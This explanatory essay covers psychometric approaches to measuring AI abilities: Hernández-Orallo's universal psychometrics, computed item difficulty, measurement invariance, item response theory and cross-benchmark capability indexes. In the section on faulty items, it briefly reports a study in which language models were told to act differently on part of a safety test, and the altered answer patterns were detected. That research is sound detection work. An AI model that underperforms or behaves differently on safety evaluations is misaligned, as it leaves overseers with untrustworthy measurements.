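# "The Measure of All Minds" and the psychometric measurement of AI

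## What does the book say is wrong with testing AI by tasks?

*The Measure of All Minds* is a book about how to measure the mental abilities of humans, animals and machines. Its author, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2017), objects to the usual way of testing artificial intelligence, in which researchers pick some tasks, run a system on them and add up the results. The total shows how the system did on those tasks but not what else it could do. Hernández-Orallo (2014) had already made much of this case in an article, *AI Evaluation*.

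Hernández-Orallo takes his tools from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits from behaviour on tests. Francis Galton, Alfred Binet, Charles Spearman and others built the modern discipline from the late nineteenth century on, partly to recruit staff and partly to find out which children needed help at school. The book's third chapter, *The Evaluation of Human Behaviour*, goes back to the Chinese civil service, whose examiners from the seventh century tested general learning rather than technical knowledge. Early psychometricians took decades to learn to distinguish a person with one highly drilled skill from a person who could cope with unfamiliar problems. Hernández-Orallo thinks AI has the same difficulty.

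The *subject* of a test is the person, animal or AI system that takes it. An *item* is a single question or problem, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of items that researchers use to score AI systems, usually by the share answered correctly. *Performance* is a subject's score on a particular set of items, so it changes when the items change. *Ability* is a property of the subject that the tester infers and compares with an item's difficulty to predict success. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic test made of long word problems has poor construct validity if children who can add fail it because they read slowly.

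### Judges, problem sets and contests

In AI's two founding definitions, John McCarthy described the field as making intelligent machines, and Marvin Minsky described it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Most researchers have in practice followed Minsky, so they check whether the machine does the task. This leads to what Hernández-Orallo calls an anomaly, in which machines keep succeeding at the tasks without being intelligent, and people then stop regarding those tasks as a matter of intelligence.

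Hernández-Orallo sorts black-box tests, which look only at a system's behaviour, into three kinds. The first relies on human judges, as in the Turing Test, where a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene had passed because it had convinced 33% of 30 judges, in five-minute conversations, that it was human. He found the publicity preposterous, since the results were not much different from what ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could manage. The deeper problem is construct validity, because the judges assess how human the machine seems, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. He is less critical of BotPrize, a contest in which players of a shooting game guess which of their opponents are bots, because its organisers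 claim to measure only believability.

Problem sets are the most common kind. His main example is the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets for machine learning. Researchers with a new algorithm would typically pick 10 or 20 of the datasets and a few rival algorithms, then report that theirs performed better. They could cherry-pick both the datasets and the rivals. Repeating each trial also wastes effort, because running 20 problems ten times each gives less information than running 200 problems once.

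In contests between systems, such as chess, poker or robot football, a system's result depends on which opponents entered. Rating systems such as chess's Elo can make results comparable from one year to the next if some entrants play in both tournaments. But if organisers keep too many old entrants for this purpose, newcomers can specialise in beating them.

### A score is a weighted average

All three kinds of test usually end in the same calculation. Hernández-Orallo gives a general formula for it, which in simpler notation comes to

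$$\text{score} = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + \dots + p_n r_n$$

The tasks, or the opponents in a contest, form a set $M$ and are numbered from 1 to $n$. The system's expected result on the first task is $r_1$, which is averaged over attempts because results can vary. The weight $p_1$ sets how much that task counts. The weights sum to one and together form the distribution $p$. The final score is therefore a weighted average of the results, and someone has to choose both the tasks and the weights.

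Often nobody chooses the weights deliberately. Every item counts the same, so $p$ is whatever mixture of items the benchmark's makers happened to collect. That mixture can affect the score more than the system does. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. On a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, it solves 76 easy items and 4 hard ones, a score of 80%. On a test with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, the same model solves 19 easy items and 16 hard ones, a score of 35%.

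One might answer that only the ranking of models matters, and that a harder test pulls everyone down together. It need not. Add a second model that solves 75% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones:

| Test | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 easy items, 20 hard | 80% | 72% |
| 20 easy items, 80 hard | 35% | 63% |

The two models tie at 70% when two thirds of the items are easy. With any other mix, one model wins, and which one depends on the share of easy items. The no-free-lunch theorems, a well-known group of results in computer science, show that in the extreme case where every possible problem is as likely as its opposite, no method beats any other on average. Hernández-Orallo considers that assumption wildly unrealistic and concludes that some methods really are better than others. But a ranking still depends on a view about which problems are likely to come up.

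The two figures, 95% and 20%, are much more informative than either total, because anyone can use them to work out what the model would score on a new mix. Hernández-Orallo proposes this remedy in the chapter *From Tasks to Tests*, where he objects to summarising many results in a single number and instead plots a subject's success against the difficulty of the items. Such a plot needs a scale of difficulty. Psychometricians traditionally base an item's difficulty on the share of people who fail it, so the scale depends on who happened to take the test. Hernández-Orallo spends a good part of the book looking for a scale without that defect.

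### High scores without the ability

The other fault, which better weights would not fix, arises when the items are public and there are not too many of them. A developer can then write a program that recognises each problem and calls up a ready-made solution. Hernández-Orallo calls this the "big switch". The program may get every item right and still be unable to solve an item of a new type.

Hernández-Orallo's best example is a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take IQ tests. It averaged about 96 over twelve tests, close to the human average of 100, with scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. They said clearly that it was not intelligent, because they had looked at the kinds of question beforehand and programmed it for those. In 2011, apparently unaware of the program, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving a battery of IQ tests to IBM's quiz-playing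 system Watson. He set two levels, one where the programmers could see the types of question in advance and one where they could not, and only a machine that passed the second would count as truly intelligent. Hernández-Orallo concedes that the 2003 program got no further than the first level. It therefore shows that IQ tests fail when the builder knows the format, but not that they fail for machines in general.

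He argues separately for the wider claim. Psychologists established the link between IQ items and mental abilities over a century of work with human subjects only. People who react faster in laboratory tests also tend to score higher for intelligence, but there is little reason to expect the same of computers. An item can have good construct validity for one kind of subject and none for another. In his later chapter for the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, Hernández-Orallo again concluded that human tests cannot be used directly to measure AI's abilities, although parts of them could be used in new tests.

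Even without a literal big switch, developers learn what a benchmark contains and build that knowledge into their systems. Hernández-Orallo says that such benchmarks evaluate the researchers, and that it was the team behind Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer, who beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Keeping test items secret helps prevent this, as does using programs to generate new ones. Publishers of professional IQ tests have long kept their questions private for this reason, but very few AI benchmarks did so when he was writing.

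### What an ability would be

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that allows it to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. He gives two reasons why having an ability is different from doing well on a set of tasks. First, an ability is necessary for a task but may not be sufficient. Driving well requires spatial ability, for example, but many people with spatial ability cannot drive. Second, the subject must be able to call on the ability when a new problem requires it. AI researchers have long held competitions for planning software, but these don't fully test the ability to plan, because the entrants are given only planning problems and a human engineer has already recognized that planning is needed.

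An OECD classification of AI tests makes the same distinction between tasks and capabilities. It lists protein folding and credit scoring as tasks, and dealing with negation and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) as capabilities.

Even specialists can easily confuse performance with capability. Hernández-Orallo is one of the several hundred co-authors of the paper on BIG-bench, a large benchmark for language models. He remarks on his website that the project measured only performance, although the paper's title includes the word "capabilities".

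### The case for task tests

Task tests are inexpensive, anyone can understand the result, and they measure performance on work close to what the system will be used for. A hospital that wants software to read chest scans needs to know how often the software misreads them, and it can find out with a sample of its own patients' scans. The hospital knows both $M$ and $p$ in the formula, so the weighted average is exactly the number it wants. A theory of the software's visual ability would not help it decide whether to buy. To test an ability, the tester must first define it and then find items that represent it, and can go wrong at either step.

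Hernández-Orallo agrees with nearly all of this. He calls task-oriented evaluation the right kind for engineering, medicine and military devices, and in 2014 he described ability-oriented evaluation as immature and warned that some proposals might point in the wrong direction. But he argues that the right kind of evaluation depends on the system. A specialised system should be tested on the task it was made for. A general one, such as a household robot or a digital assistant, has no such task, because its users will ask for things its makers never listed, and there is no $M$ or $p$ for those requests.

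A defender of task tests could propose testing general systems on many tasks, weighted by how often people ask for them. The results would fairly show how well a system serves the average customer this month, but they would be less useful to a customer with unusual work and useless for an application that nobody has tried yet. In those cases an estimate of ability would be worth having, provided that it predicts results on new items. If it doesn't, there is no reason to prefer it to the hospital's method.

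In 2014 general systems were rare, which made the argument look somewhat academic, and Hernández-Orallo gave their rarity as one reason task tests had seemed sufficient. Language models have since made general systems common. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adopts his distinction between specialised and general systems. It warns that task tests alone can draw attention to isolated successes and away from how a system handles changing conditions.

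### One framework for every kind of subject

Hernández-Orallo proposes replacing the patchwork of tests with what he calls universal psychometrics. Researchers in psychology, animal behaviour and AI each have their own tests and terms, and he wants to base them all on the theory of computation. Universal psychometrics would cover the whole "machine kingdom", which the chapter *Extended Nature* describes as the set of all computable interactive systems. Humans and other animals belong to it as special cases. In the *Preface*, he stresses that he wants to rethink existing human and animal tests for a wider range of subjects, not discard them.

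Different subjects can take different tests within a common framework. In the chapter *Universal Tests*, Hernández-Orallo draws a comparison with measuring temperature. A doctor and a volcanologist use different thermometers, because the doctor's would melt in lava, but both instruments measure the same physical quantity and can be calibrated against each other. An IQ test would likewise remain an instrument for adult humans. He also discusses tests that could work on any subject, but says they would be very inefficient when the tester already knows something about the subject.

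Testing dogs and people as well as AI makes tests harder to construct, because a test relies on assumptions about its subject (that it can read the instructions, for example), and the tester has to give some of them up. Hernández-Orallo accepts this difficulty. He thinks the boundaries between kinds of subject are breaking down, with people who rely on machines, machines that rely on people, and groups made up of both, so that a method for machines alone would soon run into cases it could not handle. A simpler reason is that people constantly compare AI systems with humans, and the comparison has no clear meaning without a shared scale.

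### Reception

The book won the 2018 PROSE Award for Computing and Information Sciences, which the Association of American Publishers gives to scholarly works. Stephen Cave wrote in the *Financial Times* that it was an important step towards a less human-centred understanding of intelligence. Detterman, who had wanted to give Watson an IQ test, endorsed the book as a "necessary first step" in uniting research on human and artificial intelligence.

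Peter McCluskey reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in March 2017. He said that the best parts, the original results, were close in quality to Judea Pearl's *Causality* and E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*. But he thought that Hernández-Orallo had achieved less of what he set out to do than Pearl and Jaynes had, that the book was "sometimes poorly focused", and that its long survey of psychometrics did not pick out what was valuable. For nearly 200 pages he wondered whether to keep reading. The C-test, a set of letter-series puzzles whose difficulty is calculated rather than derived from human results, won him over. He was disappointed to read a little later that the 2003 program could do well on that kind of test too.

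## Can a mind be measured without human norms?

An IQ score compares a person with other people. The test's publisher tries out the questions on a large sample of people and sets the average score at 100. Someone who scores 115 has done better than about 84% of the sample. A tester can compare a machine's result with the same sample, but the score may not mean for the machine what it means for a person.

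The program that averaged about 96 searched each question for keywords, as Sanghi and Dowe (2003) explain in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. When it found "number" and "sequence", for example, it tried a few standard patterns, such as equal steps, repeated multiplication and the Fibonacci series. It could also search a word list for letters that end one word and start another. It could do little else, and Sanghi and Dowe had not yet programmed it to handle matrices, directions, comparisons, pictures, codes or odd-one-out questions. They retyped most of the questions into a form it could read. When it could not read a multiple-choice question with n options, they gave it 1/n of a mark, the average score from guessing.

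The average of 96 also depends heavily on the choice of tests. The program averaged 105.5 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 78 on the other four. It did well at mathematics and patterns and badly at general knowledge and language, which Sanghi and Dowe say is often the reverse of how people do. The program could not work out from two comparisons who is the tallest of three people, which a person with an IQ of 96 can almost certainly do.

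Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, answered Detterman's challenge by pointing to this program.

### When the same score means different things

Psychometricians would call this a failure of *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if the same score means the same thing in different kinds of subject. More exactly, subjects with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each result, whatever group they belong to. A person who can repeat eight digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which helps with following a long argument. But a computer can reverse a million digits with one command whether or not it can follow an argument.

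Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, show how to check for invariance. They write a subject's answer to item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the subject's true level of the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for the item and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the trait and the answer are linked. If the loadings differ between people and machines, the two groups' scores are not comparable.

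In one example, researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers to the item that open-mindedness explains, which was 36% for the people and about 6% for GPT-4.

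This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the human figures come from 470 different subjects and the GPT-4 figures come from one subject tested repeatedly. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small differences between her answers might not reflect open-mindedness either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, though they add that the test also failed when the model played different personas. The failure of a personality test also doesn't show that tests of ability would fail. Still, they are right to ask for a check that most people who give human tests to machines have never made. Without it, even a human-looking result proves little, because personality questionnaires reverse some of their items. A subject who gives the same answer every time therefore scores near the middle of the scale, where the human averages also lie.

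### Difficulty from computation

Hernández-Orallo proposes calculating an item's difficulty instead of counting how many people fail it. He uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the computer programs that produce it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. A million repetitions of "a" have low complexity because a very short program can print them. For a million letters picked at random, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

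$K$ has two drawbacks as a measure of difficulty. It takes no account of how long the program runs, and no general method can compute it. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run on and on with no way to tell whether they will ever stop. Leonid Levin's variant, $Kt$, adds the logarithm of the running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left[\,\text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p)\,\right]$$

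The minimum is over all programs $p$ that print $x$. Suppose a 20-bit program prints $x$ in 64 steps, while a 15-bit program needs 65,536 steps. The base-2 logarithms of the step counts are 6 and 16, so the totals are 26 and 31. The 20-bit program sets the value of $Kt$ despite being longer, unless another program has a lower total. The search for this value is certain to finish, because after finding a total of 26, one can abandon any other program as soon as its total passes 26.

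The C-test applies this idea to letter series. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed it in 1998, along with the view that intelligence is the ability to find compressed explanations. Two of the published items are:

- a, d, g, j, … (answer: m)
- a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (answer: g)

A program for the first series only has to write a letter, move three places forward and repeat. The second series alternates between two sequences (a, c, e, g and a, z, y, x), so its program needs more instructions to keep track of two places in the alphabet and switch between them. On the small abstract machine that Hernández-Orallo used, the first series has a difficulty of 9 and the second has a difficulty of 12.

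The test-maker must also make sure that each item has only one good answer. The series a, b, d could continue with g, if the steps grow by one each time, or with h, if the positions in the alphabet double. Both rules are short, so the item would not qualify for the C-test. Ordinary IQ tests are less strict about this. Sanghi and Dowe quote a puzzle in which the solver must complete "wi..nt" with two letters that end the first word and begin the second, and "re", "se" and "de" all work.

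Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty of each C-test item without using human results. When he gave the test to people, fewer of them solved the items with higher calculated difficulty, and those who did well also tended to do well on a conventional IQ test. This is the best evidence for the approach.

### What the calculation leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity ($K$) depends on the machine that runs the programs. On a machine with a built-in instruction for moving along a keyboard, the series q, w, e, r, t is as easy as a, b, c, d, e. By a standard theorem, changing machines alters $K$ by no more than a fixed amount, however long the string. That amount hardly matters for very long strings, but for an item of difficulty 9 it could be larger than the difficulty itself. The usual reply is to choose a very simple machine in advance and check that another simple machine puts the items in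 much the same order. One can also cite the trial on people as a sign that the choice was sensible, but that brings human norms back in. In a review, Bayesian Investor is fairly unconcerned about these problems and considers the alphabet and its order the main arbitrary cultural bias in the test.

Using $Kt$ instead of $K$ answers the objection about computability, but only in principle. Each extra unit of $Kt$ roughly doubles the work of a search through all programs. The search is manageable for a short letter series, but nobody can calculate the $Kt$ of drafting a contract. *The Measure of All Minds* uses the same doubling to argue that steady gains in at least one part of intelligence require exponentially growing resources. Bayesian Investor thinks this probably holds for IQ too, but adds that it implies nothing simple about what a more intelligent system could do in the world.

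The C-test is also narrow, since it measures only sequential inductive inference, or finding the rule behind a series, and the 2003 program was good at series. Generating new items would not stop such a program from scoring well, because it uses a method for solving them rather than stored answers.

### Interactive tests

One way to broaden the test is to replace the series with a small world in which the subject acts. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of universal intelligence along these lines:

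$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The subject is $\pi$. Each environment $\mu$ is a program that receives the subject's actions and sends back observations and rewards, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the subject can expect there. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. The measure is a weighted sum, like a benchmark score, except that nobody picks the tasks and the weights depend only on how simple each environment is. An environment with a complexity of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20.

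Nobody can run this as a test, since there are infinitely many environments and $K$ is not computable. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a practical version. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, though a longer test gives a better one. It uses a finite sample of environments and a measure of complexity that includes running time. The environments get harder when the subject does well and easier when it does badly. The rewards balance out, so a subject acting at random can expect a total of zero.

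Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a simplified version in 2011 and gave it to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The subject moved between cells while two other moving characters, Good and Evil, left positive and negative rewards. People and Q-learning scored about the same.

That result weakened the test's claim to measure general intelligence, because nobody thinks that Q-learning is about as intelligent as a person. People may well be no better than a simple algorithm at learning a tiny, arbitrary world from scratch, but then the test measures something almost as narrow as the C-test does. Its environments had no language and hardly any social life, and they gave people few chances to use what they already knew. The weights favour such environments because simple programs rarely produce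 anything like the world in which people developed their abilities.

Hernández-Orallo's book offers a different mixture, the "Darwin–Wallace distribution", which draws on environments where subjects have had to evolve and survive among other subjects. This is a more plausible account of what intelligence is for, but it is no longer a neutral choice that follows from mathematics alone, and it would be much harder to turn into a test.

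### Ability as an area

The book's other answer is to stop averaging over all environments and plot one subject's success against difficulty. Hernández-Orallo calls this the agent characteristic curve, and he takes the area under it as the subject's ability. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 5 in bands one unit wide:

| Subject | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
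| A | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 2.5 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |

The area is in units of difficulty, so a subject that solved everything up to difficulty 2.5 and nothing harder would also get 2.5. The areas don't depend on the mix of items, because each band counts by its width and not by the number of items in it. Adding a thousand easy items to the test, for example, would not change them.

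The area doesn't show that A is dependable on easy items while B is not dependable anywhere. Hernández-Orallo's later work therefore adds a second measure, generality, which is high when a subject solves nearly all items up to some difficulty and few beyond it. Guessing can also inflate the area. On items with four options, the curve never falls much below 25%, so adding harder items keeps increasing the area unless the tester corrects for chance. Finally, the method needs a single difficulty scale for all the items on the plot, and computation has so far supplied one only for simple items.

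### Does every mind have a general factor?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*. The publisher's description of Hernández-Orallo's book includes the question of whether a universal *g* is theoretically possible.

Nothing in the theory of computation requires a general factor of ability. For many pairs of tasks, one can write a program that does the first well and fails the second, and another that does the opposite. In a population with equal numbers of both programs, the correlation between the tasks would be negative. So whether a general factor appears depends on which machines are in the sample. Among humans it may reflect shared biology and schooling, and among AI systems it may reflect similar training methods.

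Spearman's law of diminishing returns holds that *g* explains less of the difference between people at higher levels of ability. According to Bayesian Investor, Hernández-Orallo conjectures the reverse for minds in general, with typical AI systems showing a stronger general factor as they become more intelligent. This is plausible if special-purpose tricks stop working on hard problems and only general methods remain effective, but only data on the systems that people will build can test it. A more modest idea from the book has had more practical influence. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a recent method for profiling language models, credits the book with suggesting that humans, animals and machines may share a moderate number of basic abilities.

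### The return of human categories

Researchers still turn to human psychology when they want to say how close AI is to people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of human test results. There are ten abilities, each worth 10 points:

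| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual scores are more useful than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 audit of such definitions, credits the theory for its independent origin but notes that adapting the tests to AI and choosing the weights were discretionary decisions. Equal weights let strong abilities make up for a missing one, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares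 several kinds of average, some of which penalise uneven profiles. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5's single zero would bring its total to zero.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects instead that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way and is too narrow a standard. This objection has less force against Hendrycks and colleagues, who say openly that they are defining human-level AI. If the question is whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, human tasks are the right ones. But describing the results as underlying abilities is harder to justify. Human data support grouping tasks under "working memory" because people who are good at one tend to be good at the rest. Until someone shows that this also holds for AI systems, scores on some of the tasks can't be used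 to predict scores on the others, and the total measures only performance on a well-chosen list of tasks.

By September 2026 the argument had moved on to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. It also reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A tester must therefore choose whether to preserve an AI system's reasoning before there is a definite subject to measure. Human psychometrics has no ready way to handle such a result, because a psychologist never has to decide whether to test a person with or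 without her memory of the last minute.

Sühr and colleagues would replace human tests for AI with new ones. They would start by settling whether a model is an individual or a population and which traits make sense for it. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* recommends borrowing the statistical methods of human testing, such as estimating each item's value and choosing items to suit the subject. Sühr and colleagues want to keep those methods too, so the two positions are closer than that title suggests. François Chollet made much the same distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he suggested adopting the test design principles of psychometrics but not its tests. He would also test how well a system learns new skills and leave out acquired knowledge.

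Hernández-Orallo has also supported the statistical approach. He co-wrote *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), since published in *Communications of the ACM*, which argues that benchmarks of specific tasks lack a scientific basis for prediction and that psychometrics could supply one. The statistical methods can be applied to far more material than the C-test's calculations, since they need only a table of which subjects got which items right. But they estimate difficulty from those subjects' results, and Hernández-Orallo had set out to remove that dependence.

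## What does item response theory show about AI systems, and where does it break?

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table with a row for each subject and a column for each item, in which 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A computer then looks for the values of each subject's ability and each item's difficulty that make the pattern in the table most likely. One common method starts with rough values for both, then alternates between adjusting the abilities while holding the difficulties fixed and doing the reverse, until the values barely change.

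In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance that a subject gets an item right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the subject's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A subject with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0.

The three-parameter model adds two numbers for each item:

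$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The first, $a$, is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger subjects from weaker ones. If two subjects have abilities 1 and −1 and an item has difficulty 0, their chances of answering correctly are 88% and 12% with a discrimination of 2, but 62% and 38% with a discrimination of 0.5. The second number, $c$, is a floor for guessing, which would be 25% on a question with four options. With a discrimination of 1, the stronger subject's chance is 73% without that floor and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%, with it. The two-parameter model keeps $a$ and sets $c$ to zero.

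Plotting $P$ against ability gives the item's *characteristic curve*. (The agent characteristic curve in Hernández-Orallo's book keeps the subject fixed and varies the difficulty instead.)

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions to language models' answers, but most researchers choose one based on the test. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that a guessing floor makes little sense in a video game, where a player pressing buttons at random scores almost nothing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried several versions on eight safety benchmarks. Letting items differ in discrimination improved the fit on all eight, while adding a guessing floor helped on only one.

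### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Suppose two AI systems take a test of four items, all of difficulty 0:

| Item | Discrimination | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 2 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | wrong | right |
| 4 | 0.5 | wrong | right |

Both score 50%, and the one-parameter model would give both an ability of 0. In the two-parameter model, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so A has 4 points out of 5 and B has 1. The most likely ability is the one at which a subject would be expected to get that many points. For A, it solves

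$$\frac{4}{1+e^{-2\theta}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5\theta}} = 4$$

which gives an ability of about 0.86. B's ability is −0.86. On a new item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, A would have a 70% chance and B a 30% chance.

Items with high discrimination get more weight because success on them is better evidence of ability. But the discriminations are estimated from the same table of results as the abilities. If the systems in the table differ mainly in coding skill, coding items will tend to have high discrimination, and a system that is good at something else will get little credit for it.

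### Finding faulty items

Before language models became the main subjects, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied IRT to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. In studies from 2016 and 2019, they treated each classifier as a subject and each data point as an item. A data point's discrimination can be negative, meaning that good classifiers get it wrong more often than poor ones. One likely explanation is that the point is mislabeled.

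In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) look for wrong answer keys in much the same way. They add a fourth parameter, a ceiling on the chance that even a very strong system will match the official answer. They fit each item's curve twice, with the ceiling at 100% and then at zero. If the second curve fits better, stronger systems are less likely to give the official answer. Land and Bikel ran 114 language models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. In one, the official answer says that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. The makers of newer benchmarks had copied some of the other errors from older ones.

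GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. The 95% therefore partly reflects agreement among strong models, and a correctly labeled item could end up on the list if they all make the same mistake about it. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best systems disagree with the official answer, reached 91.5%. IRT was only slightly better, though it also avoids the arbitrary choice of ten systems.

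The audit also found that one reward model (a model that scores answers, often to train other models) agreed with 78% of the faulty labels, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. They told language models to be extra cautious on part of a safety test, and the method caught at least 80% of these cases when set to raise a false alarm for 10% of normal models.

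### Shorter tests

The tester learns very little from an item that a subject will almost certainly pass or fail. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an item adds, is $a^2P(1-P)$ in the two-parameter model, where $a$ is the item's discrimination and $P$ is the subject's chance of passing. It is highest when the subject has an even chance. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5.

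An adaptive test uses this measure to choose each item in light of the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at dozens of points during training and used the results to predict how each would rank on another benchmark for the same ability. The average errors, in ranks, were:

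| Method | 10 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 |

Adaptive selection helps a lot in a very short test but only a little in a long one. It also avoids bad items, since those tend to have low discrimination. About 1% of 100-item adaptive tests contained a wrongly labelled item, compared with most of the random ones.

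*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to tasks scored on a continuous scale, such as summarization and translation. Hernández-Orallo is one of the senior authors. Testing stops once the order of each pair of neighbours in the ranking is sufficiently certain. With 2% of the items, the method ordered about seven in eight pairs of systems correctly, compared with about four in five for the same number of random items. This comparison leaves out the work of estimating the items' difficulties, so the method saves work overall only if testers evaluate more than about 70 models before the benchmark goes out of date.

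### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, each of which takes the place of an item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the AI model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. Two models that took different tests can be compared because other models took both sets. A new model can therefore be compared with one from years ago that took only tests now too easy to be useful. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks.

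The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 the organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The effect of a five-point difference on expected scores depends on the benchmark. It would raise an expected score of 50% to 74% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but only to 60% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

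The newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra a value of 169, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166. Epoch AI estimates all the values together and periodically updates its data, so a model's value can change even if the model does not.

A high index value also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard expected of an employee. Models can rank highest and still fall short of that standard because the index compares them with one another, and no point on it represents competent work.

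### Too few subjects, too closely related

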